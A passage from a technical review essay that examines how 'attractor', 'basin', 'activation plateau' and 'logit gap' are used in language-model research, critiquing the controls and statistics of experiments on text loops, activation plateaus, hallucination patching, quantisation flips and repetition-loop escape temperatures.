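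The 79% escape rate also needs careful interpretation. An injection of 1,500 tokens is about 6,000 characters long, so it fills the 4,000-character window that Kaplanski measured. The embedding at that step reflects only the injected text, not the model's own, which makes an immediate change of cluster almost certain. The rate also doesn't subtract the runs that would have left their original cluster without the injection.

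### An asymmetry that mostly disappeared

At the highest doses in the full-history loop, the share of runs that moved and stayed fell from 51% at 1,500 tokens to 32% at 2,000, then rose to 41% at 3,000. One could easily invent a landscape of basins to explain this odd pattern.

Kaplanski tested several simpler explanations. The larger injections combined texts from several runs, which might have mattered, but repeating a single text gave almost the same pattern. Recording the new cluster three steps later, after the model had written something itself, roughly halved the difference. When Kaplanski continued the runs for another 50 steps, the gap between the middle dose and the average of the other two shrank from 14.3 to 3.9 points, and the confidence interval now included zero. Kaplanski designed this analysis after seeing the pattern, so it needs a replication, but the smaller gap is a good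 reason not to explain the dip with basins.

The choice of clusters had an even larger effect on some figures. When Kaplanski also used the longer runs to define the clusters, the share of the same runs that had moved and stayed by step 29 at 1,500 tokens dropped from 51% to 19%. In the main experiment, the share at 400 tokens was 16% with 12 clusters, 10% with four, and 39.5% with HDBSCAN, a method that finds dense regions without a preset number of clusters. All three figures are below half, so it still holds that most runs did not make a lasting move, but there is no single true rate. In a larger set of undisturbed runs, HDBSCAN found only two dense regions for this loop, so a move between two of the 12 clusters may stay within one larger basin.

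Kaplanski also calls a loop "attractor-like" if it meets at least three of four criteria: an earlier state predicts the final cluster with at least 70% accuracy; the loop revisits or stays in regions more than comparison runs do; the pattern of revisits agrees in at least two of three embeddings; and the runs contract, return or collapse into a narrow range. This definition is operational, and Kaplanski says that meeting it doesn't prove that the model has attractors in the classical sense.

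A loop can easily seem to meet the first criterion. For the paraphrase loop, a predictor using the state at step 10 identified the final cluster with 90% accuracy. When Kaplanski tested it on families of starting texts it had not seen, accuracy fell to 60%, so the predictor had partly learned to recognise the kind of text. For the continuation loop, accuracy fell only from 80% to 73%. That loop's clusters corresponded mainly to styles, such as sentimental narrative or technical tutorial, which texts on different topics can share.

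### Testing the bliss state

The same controls would work for the bliss state. Researchers could let two copies of a model talk for 40 messages, insert a short exchange about a plumbing problem and let the copies continue for another 60. They would compare these conversations with undisturbed ones from the same opening, some of which would end outside the bliss state by chance. A check right after the insertion would show whether it had any effect, and later checks would show whether the effect lasted.

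If the disturbed conversations left the bliss state and later returned to it, until they were in it about as often as the undisturbed ones, "attractor" would describe a tendency to return, which the current transcripts can't show. If the copies went on discussing plumbing, the state would have lasted only because nothing interrupted it. The result should also hold with a second embedding or clustering method, and with a judge from a different developer. Both groups need to keep the same amount of history, since Kaplanski's loops produced different results when only their memory changed.

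## Basins and stable regions in activation space

A basin of attraction belongs to an attractor, so we can't find one in a transformer without also finding the attractor. Researchers who study activations often use "basin" more loosely, for regions that may have no attractor. They use the word in at least four ways, and evidence for one kind of basin may be only weak evidence for the others.

### Four meanings of "basin"

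A hypothetical classifier takes a single number x, outputs "yes" with probability 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and then stops. In practice, its inputs all lie near 0.5 or near 6.

| Meaning of "basin" | What to measure | In this classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Basin of attraction | Which starting states approach an attractor under repeated updates | None, because it runs only once |
| Same-output set | Which states give the same top answer | All positive numbers |
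| Stable region | How far a state can move before the output changes by more than a set amount | Around 6, but not around 0.5 |
| Cluster | How close the states that occur in practice lie to one another | One near 0.5 and one near 6 |

When x is 6, the probability of "yes" is about 0.998, and moving x to 5 or 7 changes it by less than 0.005. Moving x from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the probability from 0.62 to 0.52. "Yes" is still the more likely answer, so x stays in the same-output set even though the probability has changed considerably.

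### Mixing two activations

Most experiments concern stable regions, also known as activation plateaus. The idea came from a theory about noise. Models probably represent more features (properties of the text, such as its language) than the residual stream has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions for these features can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature slightly activates others. A model has to suppress this noise to compute with these features, so Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) reasoned in *Interim research report* that its activations should resist small disturbances.

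In an experiment on GPT-2 small, researchers rotated the last token's activation at an early layer in random directions while keeping its length fixed. With real activations, the output probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. With random vectors that had the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output began to change as soon as the rotation started. Heimersheim, who wrote up the results, warned that they might only mean that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unusual activations.

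The random vectors may have been too easy a comparison, since they contain no recognisable features. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation down into a few directions from a long learned list. These didn't have plateaus like those around real activations either, so a plateau seems to require more than a plausible set of directions.

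Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked at what happens between two real activations. They took the residual stream at the last token after the first layer, for two prompts, and called the two vectors A and B. They then ran the rest of the model on mixtures of A and B and measured

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖,

where F(A) is the last token's residual stream after the final layer and α runs from 0 to 1 in 50 evenly spaced values. The earlier tokens always came from the first prompt. They divided each result by d(1), so every curve starts at 0 and ends at 1.

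One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" instead of "very". The model's top predictions were "quiet" and "a", respectively. As α increased, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For a pair that differed only in whether a dusty book gave off a cloud of "mist" or "dust", the curve was nearly straight.

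Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters showed a sharper jump as model size increased. The jump also became sharper during training, while untrained models gave nearly straight lines. The untrained models show that the architecture alone doesn't produce the effect, and an operational term needs this kind of comparison. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but Gemma was an exception that they did not explain.

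The straight lines are harder to interpret. Janiak and colleagues conclude that "mist" and "dust" lie in the same stable region, but that untrained models have no stable regions, although both cases give nearly straight curves. Dividing by d(1) hides how much the output changes, which would help tell these cases apart. If moving from A to B changes the output by 2 units for one pair and by 200 for another, both curves still end at 1. To show that two prompts share a stable region, we would need a small undivided distance between their outputs.

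The regions also appear to be large. A mixture usually crossed only one boundary between A and B, while hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer's MLP switched sign. Janiak and colleagues treat this as indirect evidence about size because they did not measure how far a region extends in all directions.

### Plateaus in a model that stretches differences

Farid's measurements of layer-wise stretching seem to contradict these results. Again, this is partly because the measurements concern the most sensitive direction, while a random rotation spreads its effect over hundreds of directions. The rest of the explanation depends on how the layers create the plateaus.

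Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, examined this in GPT-2 Large. The curves became flatter at the ends and steeper in the middle with each layer between the mixing and the measurement. When they fixed the outputs of all the MLPs at their average over the mixtures, so that only attention could respond to the change in α, the plateaus disappeared. Fixing the attention outputs had a much smaller effect. The softmax in attention can also produce plateaus, so fixing attention could have had the larger effect, though one reader found the result unsurprising because MLPs are nonlinear.

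The MLPs were most sensitive to their input near the boundary, in the middle of the path. Mixtures that start evenly spaced therefore spread apart near the boundary and bunch together near the two original activations. The function x → tanh(2x) similarly stretches differences around 0 and shrinks them around its attractors at ±0.957. Applying it several times to evenly spaced numbers between the attractors also produces two plateaus and a sharp jump.

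But the same curve can appear without any attraction. Shinkle and Heimersheim used a relative measure, the distance to A's output divided by the sum of the distances to A's and B's outputs. Suppose A and B start 10 units apart, with a mixture on the line between them, 1 unit from A, so its relative distance from A is 0.1. By the last layer, A and B are 1,000 units apart, and the mixture is 20 units from A and 980 from B. The mixture is now 20 times as far from A as it was at the start, but its relative distance has fallen to 0.02, which looks like a plateau.

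Plateaus therefore require only that the layers stretch some regions much more than others. To show that activations are pulled towards A, researchers would also have to report the unnormalized distances, preferably corrected for the growth of the whole residual stream. Still, "activation plateau" is close to being a mechanistic term, because the MLP experiment shows that removing specific parts of the model eliminates the effect. It would be fully mechanistic if researchers could also predict how much each MLP contributes.

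### A prediction about concept directions

The noise theory also predicts that a plateau is less robust in some directions than in others, because a model has to ignore interference but still respond when a feature really becomes active. Heimersheim and Mendel found that pushes towards another real activation changed the output sooner than random pushes did. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, by Lee and Heimersheim, later introduced a better set of comparison directions, and Heimersheim then added a note that the choice of baseline may largely explain that difference.

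In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) designed a stricter test that compares concept directions with mixtures of those directions. To get a direction for gender, for example, they averaged the differences between activations for sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They rotated an early activation towards a direction and recorded the plateau-breaking angle, the smallest rotation that changes a late layer's activations by more than a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold was half the largest change that the weaker direction could cause alone.

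They then fitted the angles for mixtures with the equation

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1.

Here α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles for the two directions alone, φ sets the mixture (45° means equal parts), and α is the plateau-breaking angle for that mixture. The exponent p measures whether the two directions are special to the model. If p is 2 and both directions alone break the plateau at 30°, an equal mixture also breaks it at 30°, so only the total size of the push matters. As p approaches infinity, the angle for the equal mixture rises to 45°, where the push along each direction is as large as the push needed in that direction alone.

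In Gemma-2-9B, the median exponent was 2.30 for 318 pairs of concept directions, which included gender, wealth, natural languages and programming languages. It was 2.02 both for random directions and for differences between randomly paired activations. The second control is especially useful because its directions are built like the concept directions, except that the paired texts have no concept in common. When the researchers gradually rotated the concept directions towards random ones, the exponent fell from about 2.4 to about 2.0. The result for concept directions also held in five other models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families.

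The effect is consistent but small. In our example, with p = 2.3, the equal mixture breaks the plateau at about 31.5° instead of 30°. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true effect may be larger, because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 for the exact directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for moderately misaligned ones.

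This is a predictive use of "activation plateau" on the scale set out earlier. The theory of error correction implied a further fact about the shape of plateaus, and an experiment with suitable controls then confirmed it. The prediction doesn't depend on attractors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention "basins of attraction" only as one alternative explanation for plateaus, another being that the model moves unusual activations back towards those that normally occur. They also report from unpublished preliminary work that searching for directions with a high exponent turns up some that don't otherwise behave like features, so an exponent above 2 is not enough to identify a feature.

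The main results come from a Gemma model, although Janiak and colleagues reported Gemma as an exception. The two studies may have used different Gemma versions, or rotating an activation may reveal plateaus in Gemma that mixing two activations does not. Nobody seems to have run both tests on the same Gemma model.

### Basins defined by their output

Nishikawa and colleagues use "basin" to mean a set whose members give the same output, and say they don't mean it in the strict sense. To find the depth at which a model enters a basin, they switched off the attention outputs in Pythia-410M from layer k onwards at every token except the last, and measured how much the predictions at the affected tokens changed. If the change is small whenever the switch-off starts at or after a certain layer, they say that the model has already selected its basin by that layer.

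Later onsets generally caused smaller changes for the tokens "recognition" and "symbolic" in one prompt, though not at every step. The two tokens followed different curves, so a prompt doesn't seem to settle all at once.

A simpler explanation is that a later onset switches off fewer attention layers. Starting at layer 5 switches off 19 of the 24, while starting at layer 23 switches off one. We would expect later onsets to cause smaller changes in almost any network, whether or not it had selected a region. A fairer comparison would switch off the same number of layers, say three, at different depths.

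Nishikawa and colleagues' definition is clear and modest, but it requires a numerical tolerance for how much the output may change. They didn't set one in these experiments, so they report no depth at which a basin is selected. They say that choosing a reliable tolerance needs tests on more models and prompts. They also warn that switching off a component may push the model into states it would never normally reach.

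### Regions that may attract

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent claim, that a model's layers funnel activations into "attracting basins". This would explain why models keep writing coherent text after researchers alter their activations. The experiments covered Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

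One study looked for basins by rotating an activation through a full circle, running each point on the circle through several layers, and measuring how fast the output moved as the angle changed. Natural activations lay in stretches where the output moved slowly, and pairs of them usually had a fast stretch, or barrier, in between. Pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones generally shared one slow stretch. Barrier height separated the two kinds of pairs well, with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996. This is the probability that a random natural pair has a higher barrier than a random artificial pair, and guessing would give 0.5.

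A stretch is slow only relative to its surroundings. If the layers double small differences within a stretch and multiply them by 10 elsewhere, the stretch counts as a basin under this measure even though differences grow everywhere. The slow stretches are therefore stable regions, but showing that they are attractors requires other evidence.

Finlayson and colleagues followed artificial activations through later layers. Natural activations grow moderately in length at each layer. Artificial ones with the same mean and covariance as natural ones often shrank at first, but their growth gradually approached the natural rate. This is consistent with the model moving them towards more natural regions. However, two activations can grow at the same rate while staying far apart. Measuring the distance from the artificial activations to the nearest natural ones at each layer would test the claim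 more directly.

They also derived a prediction about steering, which means adding a vector to an activation to change the model's behaviour. If steering works by moving an activation into a neighbouring basin, it should work best when the activation lands at the slowest point of that basin. To test this, they steered Llama from English to Chinese by adding the difference between its average activations for the two languages. They chose the vector's strength separately for each activation and compared this with using the best single strength for all of them.

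On non-Wikipedia text, where they had tuned the single strength, the share of next tokens in a non-Chinese script fell from 8.2% to 6.6%, and the share in Chinese rose from 74.8% to 77.9%. On Wikipedia text the gains were smaller, at 0.6 and 1.0 percentage points. Choosing the ideal strength for each activation would have reduced the non-Chinese share on non-Wikipedia text to 3.9%.

This specific prediction succeeded, at least for this language pair. We could have made the same prediction if we called the basins "slow regions", because the method uses only how fast the output changes and doesn't check whether activations return to the basin. The experiment therefore makes "stable region" a more useful term but doesn't show attraction. Finlayson and colleagues describe the work as largely exploratory.

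### Two claims about hallucination basins

Two papers from April 2026 connect basins to hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. In *Hallucination Basins*, Cherukuri and Varshney (2026) define a hallucination basin strictly, as a ball around the average activation for uninformative prompts such as "Hello". States that enter the ball must stay inside it through later layers and produce the same output whatever the prompt. Cherukuri and Varshney prove that states stay trapped if every layer in a block moves them closer to the ball's centre, but the proof applies to a real model only if its layers do this.

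Their main experiments instead test whether activations for correct and hallucinated answers form separate groups. They generally count a basin as present when the AUROC for telling the groups apart is above about 0.7, but this is a test for clusters. On MuSiQue, a question-answering dataset, Llama 3.2 1B already separated the groups perfectly at layer 1, before later layers could have trapped anything. A systematic difference in wording between the two sets of answers might be enough to cause this separation.

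They also moved activations for correct answers towards the hallucination centre and found that a classifier rated them as more likely to be hallucinations. Since the classifier had learned to distinguish correct answers from hallucinations, we would expect this result even if the layers did not pull activations towards the centre.

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) used patching during generation, which is closer to a test of stability. Akarlar sampled 20 completions from Qwen2.5-1.5B for each of 61 prompts. For 27 prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were hallucinated. For example, the model sometimes named Naypyidaw as the capital of Myanmar and sometimes Yangon.

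Akarlar copied activations between correct and wrong runs of the same prompt, just after the first generated token. Copying from a wrong run corrupted 87.5% of correct runs at layer 20, the most effective layer. Copying from a correct run fixed only 33.3% of wrong runs, at layer 24. Akarlar concludes that hallucination is an attractor basin that is easy for a run to enter and hard to leave.

Each percentage comes from 24 trials, three for each of eight prompts, so the two percentages correspond to 21 and 8 trials. The 95% confidence intervals are 69% to 96% for corruption and 18% to 53% for correction. The intervals don't overlap, but their calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and three trials of the same prompt probably have similar outcomes.

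Choosing the best of 28 layers also inflates both numbers. The averages over all layers were 68.5% for corruption and 16.0% for correction. Even if the true correction rate were 16% at every layer, at least one layer would more likely than not reach 33.3% in 24 trials. The corruption rate was 87.5% at the best layer, but the same kind of patch at the same layer and step corrupted 58.3% of runs in another part of the study.

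Even with these problems, a large gap remains between the average rates, but the baseline may explain it. When Akarlar reran the prompts without patching, only 10.4% of the answers were correct, so about 90% were wrong or impossible to classify. If a patch only disrupted the run and made the model answer afresh, it would spoil about 90% of correct runs and fix about 10% of wrong ones, even if there were no basin. Akarlar compares both patching rates with the 10.4% rate of correct answers, but the corruption rate should be compared with the rate of hallucinations.

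The 10.4% baseline is also surprisingly low. In Akarlar's full list of results, the 27 prompts produced correct answers in 175 of 540 completions, or 32%, and hallucinations in 55%. Even the eight prompts with the fewest correct answers averaged 16%. That baseline comes from only 48 reruns, so chance could explain part of the difference. But if the true baseline for the patched prompts were near 32%, a correction rate of 33.3% would be no improvement.

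Akarlar ran controls for correction but no equivalent ones for corruption. Copying an activation from a correct run of a different prompt, or from another wrong run of the same prompt, fixed 12.5% of wrong runs, about the same as with no patch. The most informative control for corruption would copy an activation from one correct run into another correct run of the same prompt. If many of these runs also went wrong, the patching itself would be responsible. Kaplanski's undisturbed pairs of runs served a similar purpose in the experiments on text loops.

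In the limitations section, Akarlar acknowledges the single small model, the wide intervals and the lack of any correction for testing 28 layers. Akarlar also calls the best-layer results exploratory and recommends at least 100 trials per condition, with layers chosen in advance. But the section doesn't mention the two problems that matter most for the claim of a basin, which are the missing controls for corruption and the high rate of wrong answers without patching.

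Akarlar also found that a simple predictor estimated a prompt's hallucination rate from its activations before the model wrote anything, with a correlation of 0.78. Within the three groups of prompts large enough to test, the correlation was −0.05 for prompts about invented things, −0.20 for those with false premises and 0.45 for factual ones, none of them statistically significant. The overall correlation therefore seems to come mostly from differences between the kinds of prompt, which is evidence of clusters in the activations.

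The study does show that in 23 of the 25 prompts analysed, the model's predictions for correct and hallucinated runs clearly diverged right after the first generated token. This early divergence doesn't require a basin in activation space either. Once the model has begun to write "Yangon", that text is part of the context for every later token, so the model will usually go on to describe Yangon.

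## Margins and logit gaps

Researchers have to run a model many times to find out how far an activation can move before the model's answer changes. A single run is enough to compute the gap between the two highest logits, which they often call a margin. This gap isn't a distance, although the word "margin" suggests that an answer with a wide gap lies safely inside some region. The word also has other exact meanings in other fields.

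### What each field measures

Suppose a classifier takes a number x and gives "yes" a logit of 2x and "no" a logit of 0, so it answers "yes" whenever x is positive. At x = 2, the logit gap is 4. The geometric margin, which is how far x has to move before the answer flips, is 2. Multiplying the weight by 5 raises the logit gap to 20 but leaves the geometric margin at 2.

| Term | Meaning | Unit | Example |
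|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric margin | Distance from a state to the decision boundary | That of the input or activation | 2, for the classifier at x = 2 |
| Logit gap | Lead of the top score over its best competitor | Logits | 4, for the same state |
| Stability margin (control theory) | How much a feedback loop can change before it becomes unstable | A factor or decibels for gain, degrees for phase | A factor of 2, for the loop x → 0.5x |
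| Marginal (renormalisation theory) | A disturbance that neither grows nor fades as the scale changes, to a first approximation | None | An exponent of 0 |

Stability margins apply to feedback loops, where a system's output returns as its input. The loop x → 0.5x halves a disturbance at every step. Doubling the feedback would stop disturbances from shrinking, so the loop has a gain margin of 2. A phase margin is how much further the returning signal can lag before oscillations stop dying out. A single pass through a transformer's layers has no feedback loop, so it has no stability margin in this sense.

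"Marginal" refers to a borderline case rather than a reserve of safety. In the renormalisation framework that Haggi-Mani and Rish applied to layers, changing the scale by a factor b multiplies a disturbance by b^y. If the exponent y is zero, the disturbance is marginal, on the border between relevant and irrelevant.

Training can increase score gaps without much change in the geometric margin. *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (2023) analyses a simplified attention model in which the lowest loss requires attending to one particular token. Under certain conditions, the attention parameters grow without limit, while their direction approaches the one that separates this token from the others by the largest geometric margin. The score gaps therefore keep growing after the geometric margin has almost stopped changing. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023) defines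 the best token as the one that gives the widest margin to the classifier applied after attention. These theorems describe what training favours, but they don't measure how far an activation in a trained model is from changing the answer.

### From a logit gap to a safe distance

To convert a gap into a distance, we need to know how fast the gap can change. If it changes by at most K per unit of activation, then

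safe distance = gap / K.

With a gap of 4 and a K of 10, no disturbance smaller than 0.4 can flip the decision. This guarantee may be far too cautious, since if the gap falls by only 2 per unit of distance in the worst direction, the nearest flip is at a distance of 2. Another activation with the same gap of 4 might lose 100 per unit and flip after 0.04. A logit gap alone therefore does not determine the size of a region. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with built-in robustness guarantees, makes the same point about margins without a known Lipschitz constant, which is an upper limit on how fast a network's output can change.

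*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku et al., 2018) uses a limit L on how fast the logit vector can change as the input moves. Two logits can move in opposite directions, so the gap between them can change up to √2 times as fast as the vector. If the gap between the top two logits is 4 and L is 10, the prediction cannot change while the input moves less than 4/(10√2), or about 0.28.

A guarantee about changes in the logits doesn't need L. *FragileFlow* (2026) includes a short proof that the top answer stays the same if every logit moves by less than half the gap. With a gap of 4, each logit can move by almost 2. But we still don't know how large a change to the activation would move a logit that far.

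The runner-up isn't necessarily the token that can overtake the top one with the smallest change. Suppose the runner-up's gap is 4 and can close by at most 2 per unit of distance, while a third token's gap is 6 and can close by at most 12. The third token could take over at a distance of 0.5, but the runner-up couldn't until 2. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) therefore divides each competitor's gap by the maximum rate at which that gap can close, and uses the smallest result.

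In a transformer, it is hard to find a limit low enough to be useful. *WARP* (2026) finds one close to the output. The method changes the weights of one inner layer until the model classifies a set of examples correctly with a minimum gap, then calculates a safe radius around each example's internal representation. The calculation covers only two weight matrices and an activation function, so multiplying their largest stretching factors gives the limit. An early activation passes through many more layers, and in the six-layer Pythia model that Farid measured, at least one small difference grew more than 700-fold.

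A safe distance for one vector holds only while the other vectors in the text stay the same. Du and Ma (2026) showed this in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* for models that first generate vectors for a whole text and then decode them into tokens. They kept eight vectors in each text fixed and disturbed the rest. At a moderate strength, this changed between 1.1% and 2.4% of the decoder's decisions about the fixed vectors. Du and Ma also estimated safe distances from local slopes, but some decisions flipped within the estimated distance, so they use the estimate as a diagnostic and not as a guarantee.

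### How well gaps predict flips

A logit gap can still predict which decisions will flip, even if we can't convert it into a distance. We expect this to work best when a disturbance shifts the logits by a similar amount everywhere, because we can then compare the gap directly with the shift.

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the result. This order can depend on how many prompts the computer processes together, so the same prompt may get a different answer even under greedy decoding. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared predictions from Qwen2.5-0.5B when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. Of 32,640 predictions, 62 changed, all with logit gaps below 0.05. Only 4.3% of the predictions had gaps that small.

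Other numerical changes give similar results. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) compares different low-level programs that run the same 8-bit model, and the logit gap predicts, with an AUROC of 0.942, where their tokens differ. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), the gap distinguished the steps where the token flipped from those where it didn't, but the size of the numerical error inside the layers did not.

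Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also tested whether wider gaps prevent token flips, by adding a penalty for narrow gaps to the training loss. On maths problems, the number of flips fell from 197 with ordinary fine-tuning to 128. The remaining flips still occurred at a median gap of 0.125. The penalty had made narrow gaps rarer but had not made the rounding errors smaller. It also lowered accuracy from 35.9% to 33.1%.

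Compressing a model's weights to 4 bits causes larger disturbances. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, studied this in reward models, which score answers so that a developer can train on or select the better ones. The margin m is the difference between the scores of two answers. If compression adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the margin, then

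chance of a flip = Φ(−|m|/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin of 1 flips 2.3% of the time if σ is 0.5, but 31% of the time if σ is 2. Across 30 combinations of model and compression method, between 89% and 100% of the flips had margins below 2σ.

The formula predicted the number of flips less well, overestimating the total in all 30 combinations. For language models that compare two answers directly, it sometimes underestimated flips, and in the worst case it predicted 23.6% when 37.6% occurred. The margin was a good guide to which decisions were at risk of flipping, but the flip rate had to be measured.

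For the same reason, a narrower gap doesn't always mean a less robust model. *HiFA4* (2026) uses the gap as a "robustness proxy" and reports that a simple 4-bit version of attention narrows it, even on questions the model still answers correctly. This could reflect a real loss of robustness. But if compression had only multiplied every logit by 0.8, it would have shrunk every gap by a fifth without moving any decision boundary.

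Pushing activations bears more directly on the question of distance. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, had five agents running on Qwen2.5-7B discuss health financing under greedy decoding. They pushed the residual stream at layer 27, near the output, while the model was writing selected tokens. At tokens with small logit gaps, the text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials. At tokens with large gaps, it changed in none of 2,560 trials, although some pushes were as long as the activation vector itself.

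The direction of the push mattered as much as the gap. When Shimao and Khern-am-nuai pushed in the direction that locally reduces the gap fastest, the text changed in 43% of trials, compared with 2.5% for pushes of the same sizes in the opposite direction. They conclude that the gap is a useful warning sign but not a calibrated distance. Little computation remains after layer 27, so we would expect the gap to be closely related to the effect of a push there. The relation could be much weaker in early layers.

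Rewording a question is a harder test, because it changes the activations of many tokens at once. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions and six rewritten versions of each from an existing benchmark. Qwen3-32B got 193 of 2,394 rewritten questions wrong after answering the originals correctly. The logit gap on the original question predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.869. For Gemma 4 31B, the AUROC was 0.787.

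If the distance argument is right, accounting for the model's sensitivity should improve this prediction. Hu and colleagues used slopes at a middle layer of Qwen to estimate how much each rewrite would reduce the gap, then compared that estimate with the gap itself, but the AUROC fell to 0.683. The slopes describe the effect of small changes to one token's activation, and they poorly predicted how the remaining layers processed a whole reworded question.

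Hu and colleagues got better results when they instead combined the gap with measurements of how far the rewrite had displaced the activation at a later layer and how much the next few layers enlarged or reduced that displacement. This raised the AUROC to 0.953 for Qwen and 0.910 for Gemma. But for Qwen, these measurements require running the rewritten question through 54 of the 64 layers, by which point we could finish the run and read the answer, so they are more useful for explaining failures than for forecasting them. When Hu and colleagues applied the same Qwen formula to a second set of questions, it did worse than the gap alone, with an AUROC of 0.926 against 0.956, though this set had only 15 failures.

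### The gap as a barrier

Farid treats the logit gap as the height of a barrier instead of a distance. In physics, a particle at the bottom of a well can escape if random noise pushes it over the barrier. The escape rate falls exponentially with the ratio of the barrier's height to the noise's strength. In chemistry, the Arrhenius law uses this relationship to describe how reaction rates depend on temperature. In a repetition loop, the barrier height corresponds to the logit gap between the repeated token and its best competitor, and the noise strength corresponds to the sampling temperature T.

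With only two tokens, the chance of leaving the favoured one is

1 / (1 + exp(gap/T)).

For a gap of 4, this is 1.8% at T = 1 and 0.03% at T = 0.5. In a real loop, the text can leave at any token of the repeated phrase and through any competitor. At low temperatures the smallest gap dominates, and the chance of leaving during one repetition is approximately

r ≈ m exp(−Δ/T),

where Δ is the smallest gap in the phrase and m is the number of competitors that have it.

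If the law holds, the logarithm of r plotted against 1/T should be a straight line whose slope equals the smallest gap in magnitude. For twelve GPT-2 loops, Farid found slopes between 1.05 and 1.12 times the gap. This agreement follows from the softmax formula, so it is not independent confirmation of a law from physics. Suppose a phrase has three tokens, each with one competitor, and gaps of 4, 6 and 6. The chance of leaving the phrase is 2.28% at T = 1 and 0.035% at T = 0.5. These two points give a slope of 4.18, or 1.05 times the smallest gap, because the larger gaps contribute a little. Farid calculated the escape probabilities from the model's logits with the same formula, so a model with random weights would pass the test too. Farid notes that the law follows "almost directly" from the softmax.

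The comparison with a particle is also limited, because a particle has to climb the barrier gradually, while the sampler leaves the loop in a single step.

### How the barrier grows

Farid measured how the logits change as a phrase repeats, using loops that began under greedy decoding. In both GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, 37 of 40 prompts produced such loops. In GPT-2, the median smallest gap rose from 0.36 in the second repetition to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. It was larger in the sixth repetition than in the second in all 36 loops that Farid could compare. The barrier therefore grows while the model is in the loop. This is an empirical finding about the model, because the softmax formula doesn't determine how the logits change with repetition.

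A text can be trapped in a loop forever only if the logit gap keeps growing. Suppose a loop repeats one token, which has one competitor, at T = 1. If the gap starts at 4 and rises by 1 with every repetition, the text has less than a 3% chance of ever leaving. If the gap stays at 4, about half of all texts leave within 38 repetitions, and every text leaves eventually. Farid also proved that a gap growing with the logarithm of the number of repetitions would create a threshold temperature, below which some texts never leave.

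In most loops the gap seemed to level off. A saturating curve fitted better than a straight line or a logarithm in 21 of 36 GPT-2 loops and 26 of 37 Pythia loops, with median final gaps of 4.2 and 3.6. A slow logarithmic rise is hard to rule out, because the runs had only 320 tokens and the median GPT-2 phrase had 23, so a typical loop repeated at most about 14 times. Farid also found that the model's final hidden states became almost the same from one repetition to the next. Since the logits depend only on these states, this is further evidence that the gap levels off.

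Once the barrier has levelled off, we can calculate the temperature at which half of the texts have left after N repetitions:

T ≈ Δ / ln(mN / ln 2).

With a logit gap of 4 and one competing token, the temperature needed to leave a loop is 1.50 for 10 repetitions and 0.55 for 1,000. It falls roughly as 1/ln N, where N is the number of repetitions. In GPT-2, the median temperature fell from 0.67 for one repetition to 0.40 for 1,024.

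This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Farid's runs stopped short of 1,024 repetitions and the longer predictions reuse the escape probability from the last recorded repetition. This assumes a constant barrier, from which the 1/ln N decline follows by arithmetic. The best fit for GPT-2 also needed a barrier of 7.0, well above the measured 4.2, because many competitors contribute to escape at these temperatures. The main findings are that the barrier grows and that it depends on model size. The median final gap rose from 3.0 in the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, to 4.8 in one with a billion.

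Many deployed models don't sample from the whole vocabulary, so their text may never leave a repetition loop. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If p is 0.9 and the repeated token always has a probability of at least 0.9, no other token remains and the loop can't end. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) calculates the effect of subtracting a fixed penalty from the logits of repeated tokens. A penalty of 2 raises the probability at which the loop locks from 0.9 to 0.985. A fixed penalty therefore fails once the logit gap between the repeated token and the others is large enough, but a penalty that grows with each repetition can still break the loop.

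### Using the barrier to control generation

Farid used this analysis to build three controllers for GPT-2 and compared them with a fixed temperature. A text counted as coherent if it was neither much more repetitive than human writing nor too unlikely under a second language model. The best fixed temperature, 0.8, produced coherent texts 82% of the time.

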